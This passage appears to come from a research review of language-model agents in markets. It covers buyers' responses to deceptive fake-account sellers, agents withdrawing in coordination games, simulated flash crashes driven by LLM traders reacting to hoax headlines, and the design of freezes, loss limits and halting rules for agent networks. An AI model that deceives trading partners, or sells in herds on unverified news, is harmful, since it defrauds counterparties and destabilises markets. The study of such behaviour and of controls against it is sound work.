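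Buyers cut back but did not stop buying, making about 10 bids per step when three accounts were fake and about 6 when nine were. The deceiver's share of sellers' revenue rose from less than 5% to between 10% and 17%, depending on which model controlled the buyers. If buyers had chosen at random, nine fake accounts out of 12 would have attracted about three quarters of the bids, so the buyers were avoiding mainly the fake accounts.

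Honest sellers kept almost perfect reputations, while the fake accounts' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues do not report honest sellers' sales separately, but a rough estimate is possible if the deceiver's share of bids was close to its share of revenue. On that assumption, nine honest sellers shared about 9.5 bids per step when there were three fake accounts, and three honest sellers shared about 5 when there were nine. Each remaining honest seller therefore probably attracted more bids than before, and the honest sellers' total fell largely because there were fewer of them.

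Buyers may still have suspected honest sellers. If each account offers one car, a buyer facing nine fake accounts would see no honest offer about 16% of the time. That alone would reduce 10 bids to about 8.4, but bids fell to 6. The rest of the drop could reflect undue caution, but buyers also had fewer honest offers to choose from and may have found none at a good price.

In another respect the buyers withdrew too little. With six fake accounts in the market, buyers controlled by Gemini 3 Flash lost heavily on average. Karten and colleagues then told buyers to check each price against the claimed quality, the seller's reputation and their own past purchases. The instruction cut the deceiver's revenue share by about 30% and brought buyers close to breaking even. The number of bids stayed about the same, so the buyers did better by judging individual sellers more accurately rather than by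 withdrawing from the market.

Agent Bazaar also includes a market that failed because firms ran out of money, not because they grew suspicious. Five firms sold the same product for 365 simulated days and undercut one another until many were selling below cost. On average, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, but none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Each bankruptcy removed a competitor, which should have made it easier for the others to stay, and in the Gemini market the survivor eventually charged more than three times its cost.

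### Retreat without an adversary

Agents also hold back from partners that have no instructions to harm them. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of agents share a limited supply of resources, such as wood, stone and gold. Each agent had private projects that needed particular combinations of resources. The agents could send up to five messages each before choosing their purchases simultaneously. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the supply, both got nothing. Three models played 720 four-round games in total.

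Yao and colleagues used a language model to judge the rounds, and it labelled 940 of them, or 32.6%, as "coordination withdrawal". They define this as an agent settling for a poor or unworkable set of purchases when a better workable plan was available, because conflict, a cancelled round, an unpredictable partner or an earlier failure made coordination seem risky. The definition excludes fallbacks that the agent and its partner openly negotiate.

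In one example, both agents wanted 6 of the 10 units of stone. They agreed on 5 each without comparing what they could earn from other divisions. The judge called this a retreat, although many people would call it a compromise.

The judge agreed fairly well with people on the 40 rounds that both labelled, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Another model found withdrawal only about half as often as the people did, so the rate depends considerably on the judge. The label appeared in 66.4% of rounds that avoided cancellation but fell short of the best joint result. That link partly follows from the definition, which requires a better plan. The judge also applied the label to 11.9% of rounds with the best joint result, which suggests some errors unless the better plan would have favoured only one agent.

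To find out how much private information mattered, Yao and colleagues ran 120 more games in which both agents could see all the projects. All of these games paired Qwen 3.5 Flash with GPT-5 mini.

| Measure | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds cancelled because agents asked for too much | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Joint reward as a share of the maximum | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds in which agents held incompatible beliefs about the task | 37.5% | 1.0% |
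| Rounds with an equal split that was not the best plan | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds in which an agent broke a public commitment | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Poor but workable plans that the pair repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Transparency cleared up misunderstandings and kept some rounds from being cancelled, but agents broke promises almost as often as without it and became more likely to stay with a mediocre plan. Yao and colleagues do not report how often agents withdrew when all the projects were visible, so the experiment doesn't show whether private information caused the withdrawals.

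The retreats did not usually build into a breakdown. When both agents got nothing because they had asked for too much, the following round produced a positive score 83.3% of the time. Each agent had only one partner at a time, so an observer could not tell whether an agent retreated because it distrusted that partner or would have retreated from anyone.

### Suspects or everyone

A market can survive if its members avoid only those they have reason to suspect, because honest participants can still trade with one another. Agents seem to do this when they have information about individual partners, as the buyers in Agent Bazaar did using reputations. In Ng and Shen's market, agents that could both drop neighbours and see reputation scores did almost as well with 16 saboteurs as with none.

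A warning that names nobody can have a broader effect. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to agree on a number, giving them no reason to prefer one over another. When the instructions mentioned that malicious agents might be present, although none were, groups running on Qwen3-14B reached a valid agreement in 59.1% of games. Without the warning, they succeeded in 75.4% and took half as long. Groups that failed usually ran out of time rather than choosing a bad number.

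This is good evidence that suspicion of no one in particular can slow a whole group. The size of the effect is less certain, because the instructions without the warning also told agents that everyone was honest, which may account for part of the difference. The agents were also trying to agree on a number with nothing at stake, so the result may not carry over to trade. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a remedy that does not depend on trust, in which fixed rules filter the proposals agents receive from one another. These rules restored agreement in groups where every agent could communicate with every other.

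*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) provides the clearest case of agents withdrawing from every counterpart. Four customers choose among four sellers, all controlled by GPT-5.1. Each customer has either a large or a small problem, and only the sellers know which. A seller can charge for the expensive treatment but supply the cheap one, which solves only small problems. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6.

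When the market ran once with no protective rules, customers avoided all sellers that had no set goal or were told to maximise their own income. This was sensible, because sellers without a set goal charged an average of 8 for the expensive treatment, and a customer who paid that much for the cheap treatment would lose 3 on average. All four sellers had the same instructions, so customers had no obviously honest one to choose. When the rules required sellers to solve every problem, all the customers entered the market.

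It is less clear why the customers withdrew, because they seem to have responded more to prices than to the sellers' incentive to cheat. In another version, a seller had to charge for the treatment it supplied. Customers all entered at average prices of 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable for sellers whatever problem the customer had. They all stayed out at prices of 5 and 9, which gave sellers no reason to cheat. A customer reasoning about the sellers' private information should have done the opposite.

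Over 16 rounds, sellers lowered their prices and nearly all customers came back, even though most sellers that had not been instructed to care about customers kept cheating. In one version, customers could recognise individual sellers that were maximising their own income, but still did not avoid them effectively. The customers together earned $55, compared with about $102 if they had stayed out. Their return therefore did not show that they had good reason to trust the sellers again.

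None of these markets shows a chain in which one agent's withdrawal causes another's. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tests more directly whether distrust spreads, using groups of three agents that decide how much to contribute to a common fund. The researchers replaced agents that remembered two rounds with agents that remembered 80. The remaining short-memory agent kept trying to cooperate even when it was grouped with two long-memory agents. Communication can help agents recover after cooperation has failed. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), after both sides had defected, one type of agent returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.09 when it could not send messages and 0.22 when it could.

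## Halting rules tested on simulated language-model traders

Unlike the agents in those markets, who chose whom to deal with, traders in a stock market share a price, so each large sale changes what all the others see. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, simulated a stock market with hundreds of language-model agents and tested which halting rules keep them from crashing it. They had reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none of the seven that came with code enforced a loss limit outside the model.

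### What three models do with 300 shares

Wang and Saxena first measured how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash trade. Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each. Each description gave a share's recent prices and the model's holding of 300 shares, either just bought or at a 3% loss. The price had moved between −6% and +6% over the previous five minutes. Half the descriptions also contained an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

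DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole holding. Without the report, the models differed. Luna never traded. Gemini often bought after a fall if its shares were new, but sometimes sold if they were already losing money. When DeepSeek was already at a loss, it sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall.

DeepSeek seems to have sold to limit its own losses, not because it suspected better-informed sellers. A falling price is the same evidence about what other traders know whether or not the holder is already losing money, so a model acting on that suspicion should have sold newly bought shares too. The descriptions also included nothing about who was trading, so the models had no particular counterpart to suspect.

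The researchers then replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. A fake press release in 2000 cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value in 16 minutes, and all three models sold every time they saw an adapted version. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold at least 90% of the time in response to a false tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press's account in 2013 and to a fake 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna nearly always held its shares in those two cases, usually writing that the news needed confirmation.

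Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the tweet mentioned "the President", but in only 28% when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original had. When it did not sell in response to the original, it usually identified the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Gemini had apparently memorized the event, which would not help it against a new hoax.

### A market with up to 800 agents

The simulation covers an hour of trading, second by second, in a share worth $100. Value traders buy 80 shares per second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell when it is above. Each agent manages 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, with decisions spread over the cycle. Wang and Saxena chose that interval because TradingAgents, a popular open-source trading program, took at least that long to reach one decision. An agent buys or sells with the probability measured for similar conditions, rather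 than by calling a model each time. An agent that sells puts its whole holding into one order.

Each share of net selling initially lowers the price by $0.0004, so one agent's sale lowers it by 12 cents. To simulate the loss of market depth in a crisis, this price impact rises with the volatility of the last 60 seconds, up to five times its initial level, where the same sale lowers the price by 60 cents.

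Wang and Saxena tested three shocks in separate runs, each starting after ten minutes:

- a false headline, the report of an investigation, which reaches each agent with probability 14/15
- a smaller outside sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6% if no agents are present
- a larger outside sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, which lowers it by 9.2%, about as much as in May 2010

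The value traders' demand largely determines the last two figures. The larger sale comes to 733 shares per second, and value traders buy at that rate when the price is $9.17 too low.

### Which of the crashes are cascades?

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall to at least 5% below the share's value. After the false headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2% of runs, 150 agents in 30% and 200 agents in 92%. With 400 agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents followed. At its lowest, the price had fallen by nearly 10% on average. It recovered within minutes as the value traders bought.

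Most of this selling is a response to the same headline, not a cascade. Luna never traded on a price change alone, yet Luna agents crashed the market almost as often as the others. In another test, the researchers called Luna for every decision in the ten minutes after the headline instead of using the measured probabilities. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same number as with the probabilities.

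The outside sales are a better test of whether agents react to prices. The larger sale lowered the price by 9.2% without agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800. Gemini agents added much less to the fall, and Luna agents added nothing. The smaller sale, which the market could absorb without agents, triggered a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents. Runs with and without agents had the same random price movements, so the agents caused the additional fall.

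It is less clear how far the agents were reacting to one another. The first agents to sell did so about four minutes after the outside seller started, when the five-minute sale was almost over. These agents had seen little except the outside seller's effect on the price. When Wang and Saxena shortened the decision cycle to one minute, agents had time to respond to each other's sales, and 400 of them deepened the fall to 35.9%. That looks much more like a cascade, and it suggests that faster models could make such a market less stable.

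The probabilities behind these results come from only nine answers for each combination of price change, headline and holding. When the researchers resampled the answers, the 17.3% figure varied only between 15.8% and 18.1%. The results for Gemini, which seldom sold on prices alone, are far less certain. 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sale into a crash in none to all of the runs, depending on the resampled answers.

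### What thinning liquidity adds

Wang and Saxena held price impact at its initial level to isolate the effect of disappearing liquidity. With 200 DeepSeek agents, no runs crashed after the headline, while 93% of the matching runs with thinning liquidity did. With 400 agents, every run crashed even with price impact fixed.

The value traders' demand explains the difference. If 187 of 200 agents see the headline and sell over four minutes, they sell 233 shares per second on average. Those sales would push the price only about $2.90 below its value if they were evenly spaced, but orders sometimes bunch by chance. Five sales in quick succession lower the price by 60 cents in a calm market and by up to $3 in a volatile one, which is enough to turn an ordinary fall into a crash. Four hundred agents sell twice as fast and push the price down by about $5.80 even without bunching, so they can cause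 a crash without thinner liquidity.

Thinning also accounts for about half of the agents' contribution to the larger fall. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 13.4% without thinning and to 17.3% with it.

### The exchange pause and its moving reference price

The next table compares four protective rules. Each figure is the average of the deepest falls below the share's value with 400 DeepSeek agents.

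| Rule | False headline | Smaller outside sale | Larger outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no rule | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second-source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Rule-based freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits together | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

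The exchange pause is a simplified version of Limit Up-Limit Down with 5% bands. It did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents, because its reference price, a five-minute average, fell along with the price. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The five-minute average is then $96.80 and the lower band is $91.96, so the price is still just above the band. If the price fell four times as fast, it would reach the band after about 40 seconds, at around $94.70.

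The actual rule is a little more sensitive because, according to the LULD Plan website, the reference price changes only if the new average differs from it by at least 1%. In the example, the band could therefore have been almost a dollar higher, and the falling price would have reached it. The actual rule might halt trading in some crashes that the simulated one missed, if the price stayed at the band long enough.

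The pause helped more in the larger outside sale. It stopped trading twice per run on average and prevented more than half of the additional fall caused by the agents.

### A freeze outside the model

The rule-based freeze does not use the language model. If the price falls within 60 seconds by more than three times its normal variation over that period, the agents cannot place new orders for ten minutes. In this market that is a fall of roughly 20 cents, so two agents selling in the same minute are about enough to trigger it. The freeze also blocks orders that agents have decided on but not yet placed. It reduced the average fall after the headline to 1.1% and removed the agents' effect on both outside sales.

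Wang and Saxena argue that the exchange pause can't replace such controls because it responds to price alone, but the freeze also responds only to price. The freeze works better here because its trigger is far tighter and it compares the price with the price a minute earlier. It also stops only the agents, so everyone else can keep trading.

The simulation probably makes the freeze look safer than it would be in practice, because its value traders never run out of money, never doubt what the share is worth and never leave. The agents can therefore all stop at once without leaving sellers short of buyers. In May 2010, many of the programs that paused automatically belonged to firms that others relied on to buy. A freeze on market makers' programs could remove liquidity in the same way.

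The freeze also has a drawback: the agents' own trades sometimes set it off on quiet days. In an hour without a shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents, which trade more, 2.4 times. Each freeze lasts ten minutes, so Gemini agents could be frozen for up to 24 minutes of the hour. Raising the trigger to five times the normal variation reduced the averages to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini, and the freeze and hard limits together still kept every fall within 1.5 percentage points of its size without agents.

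Shareholders may worry that a freeze will trap them when bad news is true. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the share's actual value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who kept their shares. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. The benefit again depends on value traders who know what the share is worth and keep buying.

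### Why a limit should stop an agent and not sell its shares

The hard limits cap each agent's holding at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3%. They completely prevented agents from deepening the larger outside fall. They were less effective against the headline because agents sell on news before they have lost anything. After the headline, 6% of runs with 400 agents still crashed.

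A stop-loss order has the same 3% trigger but sells the agent's shares. Across the three models and three shocks, these orders caused the share price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The other 50 were probably the runs in which Luna agents met the smaller outside sale, since a 2.6% fall would not have reached the trigger.

According to *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (Bainier, Fyon and colleagues, 2026), forced sales can cascade if a further 1% fall in price triggers enough sales to lower the price by more than another 1%. In Wang and Saxena's calm market, sales by nine agents are enough to lower a $100 share by another dollar before value traders respond. Once price impact has risen fivefold, sales by two agents are enough. When 400 agents use the same 3% trigger, a small fall can force far more than nine of them to sell.

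An agent that stops trading at its limit breaks this chain, because reaching the limit no longer adds a sale. Morris and Shin's traders run because a loss limit forces each of them to sell, and the stop-loss orders fail for the same reason. The freeze can't stop the collapse either, because stop-loss orders bypass it by going through the broker. All 150 runs with the larger outside sale collapsed even with the freeze in place.

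Bainier and colleagues' model measures each fall against a moving average, as the exchange pause does, so a slow fall triggers few stop-loss orders and a fast one triggers many. Using a moving average therefore lets a slow decline escape the pause, but it also makes stop-loss orders less dangerous during that decline.

The agents' identical limits probably contributed to the scale of the collapse. In an earlier simulation, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), each trader has its own randomly drawn trigger and gradually stops selling as it revises its estimate of a fair price. Forced sales in such a market would be more spread out, although they could still set off further forced sales if enough triggers were close together.

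US brokers already have to keep some limits outside their customers' trading programs. An SEC rule requires brokers to have pre-trade risk controls under their direct and exclusive control. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, which supervises US brokers, reports that some firms have not set reasonable limits on orders.

### Checking the news

The second-source check lets an agent act on a headline only after another source confirms it. It removed the agents' effect after the false headline but made no difference after the outside sales, when the agents were reacting to prices.

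The check is much less effective when it fails for some agents. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, 88% of headline runs crashed. When it failed for a quarter of 800 agents, 80% to 100% crashed, depending on the model. In both cases, the check missed about as many agents as are needed to cause a crash when there is no check. Adding the freeze and hard limits prevented a crash in every run with 400 agents, even when the check missed half of the agents.

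A second source is useful only if it is independent, because a news site that copies a false report may appear to confirm it. A check that looks only at who published a story would probably have accepted the replayed hoaxes, which came through a wire service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts.

### Slower, smaller and more varied sales

In most runs, all the agents have decision cycles of the same length, which concentrates their sales within four minutes. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, only 13% of headline runs with 400 agents crashed, but 97% of those with 600 agents did.

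Splitting sales had a similar effect. When each agent sold in four parts, 200 agents caused no crashes after the headline, but 400 still crashed the market every time. Both measures give the value traders longer to buy, so the market can absorb more sellers, though still a limited number.

The researchers also varied the agents' instructions, telling them to act as buy-and-hold savers, value investors, retirees, day traders or momentum traders, who follow recent price moves. After the headline, the savers and value investors held their shares, and 200 DeepSeek agents caused a crash in only 4% of runs. Luna agents had ignored prices when they all had the same instructions, but with momentum traders among them, 400 Luna agents turned the smaller outside sale into a crash in every run. Variety among agents helps only if it doesn't add traders who sell because others are selling.

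The number of agents needed for a crash also depends on the market's depth. In a market ten times deeper than the original, 2,000 agents seldom caused a crash after the headline, but 3,000 nearly always did. The original resembles the market for a thinly traded share, so its figure of a few hundred agents shouldn't be applied to a large company's shares.

### Liquidity that disappears by formula

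Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CrashGym*, simulate a market maker more directly. It posts orders at 40 prices on each side of the market, and after an outside shock it reduces the quantity at each price according to a formula:

quantity = normal quantity × max(0.25, 1 − strength × stress / scale).

Stress is how far the last price is below its pre-shock level, plus the size of the latest price change, both in half-ticks (half the smallest price step). Strength and scale, which vary between simulated markets, determine how readily the market maker withdraws.

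Suppose the normal quantity is 40 units, the strength is 0.5 and the scale is 40. If the price drops 20 ticks in one step, stress is 80, with 40 from the fall and 40 from the latest change. The formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 80/40, or zero, so the minimum of a quarter applies and the market maker offers 10 units at each price. If the price stays where it is in the next step, stress drops to 40 and the quantity rises to 20. The quantity returns to 40 only when the price has recovered and stopped moving.

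This market maker never widens its spread or leaves. Much of the loss of depth does not depend on stress. In every simulated market, the market maker offers 400 units at each price just before the shock, then drops to its normal 24 to 56 at the moment of the shock, regardless of how the price has moved.

In *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026), market makers can leave the market completely. Each cancels its quotes when recent volatility exceeds its own threshold, so rising volatility removes them one after another. The researchers used a language model to choose plausible ranges for the thresholds and other behaviour before the simulation began, but the model did no trading. Values drawn from those ranges produced market crashes in 17.6% of runs, compared with 0.8% for values drawn from much broader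 ranges.

In Wang and Saxena's market, agents sell because of news or prices, and in all three simulations a programmed rule removes liquidity. No agent withdraws out of suspicion that its counterpart is better informed. This matters for halting rules because such suspicion can arise in a calm market. A market maker that kept losing small amounts to informed customers would have good reason to widen its spread before volatility rose, and a freeze triggered by a sudden fall would not take effect.

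### Forced debt reduction or a standing bid

Lu and colleagues use their simulated crashes to test whether a language model can choose a suitable rescue. One trader has borrowed heavily to buy between 160 and 240 units, so the shock may start a loss spiral like the one Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe. The market maker may also be withdrawing. Some simulated markets have both problems, some only one and some neither.

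The agent must choose between two measures that take effect shortly before the shock. The first makes the indebted trader sell half of its holding. The second is a standing bid from a rescue account, which offers at every step to buy 40 units at the best current price. When the market maker has cut its quantity to 10 units per price, the bid adds as much as the market maker offers at four prices. The bid does not guarantee a minimum price, because it follows the market down.

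Selling in advance removes much of the danger of forced sales, and the standing bid replaces some of the missing depth. The timing favours selling in advance, because the indebted trader sells while the market maker is still quoting 400 units at each price. A real authority would seldom know that a crash was a few steps away, and reducing debt during the crash would add to the selling.

Lu and colleagues scored each choice by running both measures in the same market. The score reflects how far and how long the price stayed below its earlier level, as well as the measure's costs. Regret is the difference in score between the better measure and the one the agent chose, so it is zero for the right choice and large for a serious mistake.

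Luna made 48 choices in 24 new markets. When it saw only a summary of the market without a shock, its average regret was 8.9. When it could first try both measures in a laboratory copy of the market, with different random events, its average regret fell to 3.8. The number of correct choices rose only from 30 to 37, so avoiding mistakes with higher regret accounted for much of the improvement.

The evidence that experiments help is encouraging but not conclusive: a two-sided test gave p = 0.075. When the laboratory returned results from an unrelated market, average regret was 6.5, and the difference from the genuine laboratory could be due to chance. Luna may therefore have benefited partly from learning what such crashes generally look like, not only from testing the market it had to protect.

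Two other versions of GPT-5.6 completed too few choices for a comparison. In an earlier, exploratory study, all four models that Lu and colleagues tested had lower average regret with a laboratory than without one. Every test used the same basic kind of crash, and no agent had to decide whether or when to step in.

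## Current exposure and proposals for halting networks of AI agents

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 agents with $30,000 of shares each could crash the market for a thinly traded share. Far more agents can already trade in real markets. By 29 September 2026, over 150,000 customers of Robinhood, a US broker for individual investors, had opened accounts in which AI agents can trade. According to Robinhood (2026), agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account. Many of these uses were probably requests for prices rather than orders, and neither figure measures how much money the agents control.

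To match the $4.1 billion sale of May 2010, the 150,000 accounts would have to hold about $27,000 each and all sell the same thing within 20 minutes. A thinly traded stock would be much easier to crash. The simulated agents held $12 million of shares between them. If real accounts held $1,000 on average, 8% of them could together own that much of a single stock.

Robinhood has since announced agents built into its own app. They can spend only the money in a separate account, and customers must approve each trade unless they turn that setting off. This should slow a rush to sell. A planned feature called Loops would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock.

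Financial firms give their agents less freedom. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents.

| What the agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Act within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone, but need human approval for some actions | 22% |
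| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Execute trades, make payments or approve customer outcomes, now or within a year | At most 9% |

Two percent of the 105 firms is about two. The regulators cautioned that the results describe only the firms that took part. Other surveys report different figures, partly because they count different things. Seers (2026) cites a University of Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms used agentic AI. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* describes a global survey in which over half of firms were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had moved past the pilot stage.

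None of these figures counts language-model agents that work as market makers, whose withdrawal would remove liquidity most directly.

### Shared models and correlated decisions

Robinhood's customers choose from a short list of models. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports a choice between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *Robinhood发布可离线自动交易的AI智能体，面向近3000万普通投资者* (2026), lists GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8. Robinhood is offering GPT-6 Luna free until the end of the year, which may concentrate use further. An earlier version, GPT-5.6 Luna, sold in 77% of cases when Wang and Saxena showed it a false headline, but GPT-6 Luna may behave differently.

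The evidence that different models decide alike comes mostly from experiments. Wang and Saxena review studies in which eight language models made correlated predictions of share prices, and in which more capable models acted more alike after reading the same misleading commentary. In another study, ten forecasting models in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has errors with the same correlation ρ, then n forecasters are worth

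n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten to be worth 1.4, ρ must be about 0.68. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of forecasters would be worth less than 1.5.

Correlated forecasts make it more likely that agents will leave together, and their departure could start a cascade among the participants who remained.

An outage at a shared supplier could also remove many agents at once, which would look like a mass withdrawal even though no agent had suspected anything. In the UK survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024.

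### What officials have warned about

Officials' warnings go well beyond what anyone has measured. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed the effects of AI agents on markets and payments. Seers reports that the Bank was considering emergency controls, such as kill switches, that could restrict or halt trading across the whole market after a collapse caused by faulty AI. Breeden also said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, though this could change quickly.

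The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole financial system. In November it judged that firms still made only limited use of agents in systemically important functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and the interactions between them.

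Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, came closest to describing cascading withdrawal when he warned that AI trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank of England is studying such agents with the Bank for International Settlements in Project Logos, which simulates markets with AI portfolio managers. Portfolio managers are usually customers of market makers, so the project may reveal more about herd selling than about why market makers withdraw.

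US Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned on 16 November that reliance on AI models could cause herd-like trading, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Reuters also reports that 87% of respondents to a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk. This is weak evidence of concern about trading agents, because the respondents pointed to cyberattacks, complex financing and disappointing AI earnings.

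Barr also said that agents could speed up bank runs (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). Experts interviewed for Crosman's *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (2026) thought technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made such runs unlikely any time soon.

Legislators have mostly asked questions. Wang and Saxena report that in June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by AI agents at registered brokers. In Britain, parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank disagreed and said it was running scenarios and simulations. The FCA's *The Mills Review* expects risks to shift from harm within one firm towards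 harm across the system, but advises against rushing to write rules.

### Proposals beyond exchanges

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., February 2025) treats destabilising dynamics as one of several sources of risk when AI agents interact. Its examples include feedback loops, cycles, chaos and sudden transitions between states. A cascade of withdrawals could combine a feedback loop with a sudden transition. The paper recommends research on monitoring and stabilising such systems but does not design a particular halting rule.

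Tomašev and colleagues' *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) discusses economies in which AI agents trade with one another, particularly how easily trouble could spread from them to the human economy. A related paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), proposes circuit breakers among other controls. A clear boundary around such an economy would make a halt easier, because the operator could stop all activity inside it while outside business continued. But the operator would still have to decide what triggers a halt, how long it lasts and how trading resumes.

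*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, funded by the Australian government, with three tiers based on who has the power to act. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent and can halt them all. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, so they need to settle in advance who can stop another organisation's agent. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority.

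Reid and colleagues' analytical framework identifies who could act on each risk and, where nobody can, describes the gap. They say it makes no policy recommendations. They do not directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, which could become common if more people use agents to shop and trade.

### Designing a halt

On an exchange, a halting rule can use the price as its trigger. A network of agents that share data or buy services from one another may have no common price, so its operator could instead base a halt on how many offers agents accept, how much the terms of those offers have worsened, or how many partners each agent will still deal with.

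If agents that normally accept 60% of offers started accepting only 30%, the operator would know that they had withdrawn, but not whether the cause was suspicion, a shortage of money or worse offers. Refusals that fall mainly on a few partners would point to suspicion of those partners. To detect a cascade, the operator would also need to know what each agent had seen before it refused.

A halt can stop harmful activity such as forced selling, but agents that have withdrawn defensively have already stopped dealing. In that case, a halt is mainly useful for giving the operator time to check a rumour, publish what it finds and bring participants back together.

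The operator must also decide who may trigger a halt. If each of 20 agents has a 0.1% chance per day of raising a false alarm, and any one of them can stop the network, false halts occur about seven times a year. If two must raise the alarm on the same day, and their errors are independent, a false halt occurs about once in 15 years. But if all 20 run on the same model and always make the same mistakes, requiring two alarms adds no protection, because agreement between copies of one model is poor evidence that an alarm is real. A false halt then occurs about every three years under either rule.

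A halt can stop one agent, one kind of action or the whole network. Stopping one agent limits the disruption but may leave its partners with unfinished deals. For example, an agent that has bought goods for a customer would be stuck with them if the operator froze the agent that had agreed to deliver them. Market makers faced a similar problem when they lost hedges in October 2025. An operator could instead block new deals while letting agents complete or cancel existing ones.

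The length of a halt should depend on how quickly the participants can respond. Five seconds was long enough for trading programs in May 2010. The agents in Wang and Saxena's simulation decide once every four minutes, so only about 2% of them would reach a decision during a five-second pause. A longer halt would give more of them time to reconsider, but would also delay honest business.

How activity resumes matters most if agents lose money by returning alone, as the market makers do in Aldridge's model. If each agent chose when to return, they could all end up waiting for one another. The operator could instead collect offers during the halt and reopen only once enough agents had committed to return. It could also limit the size of early deals, so that agents can test their suspicions without risking much money.

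### Duties to keep offering terms

An authority could also require some participants to stay. Later in 2010, US exchanges banned stub quotes like those seen that May. Market makers in large companies' shares must now quote within 8% of the best market price for most of the day. This rules out a bid of one cent, but a market maker could still bid about $92 for a share trading near $100. In the illustration based on Glosten and Milgrom's model, no uninformed customer would pay a half-spread above 6, so a quote 8 away from the price would attract none of them.

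EU rules published in 2017 require firms with market-making agreements to quote for at least half of daily trading hours. The duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, which include extreme volatility and a firm's inability to manage its risks prudently. These exceptions protect firms from ruin, but they also release market makers from quoting when other traders most need them to.

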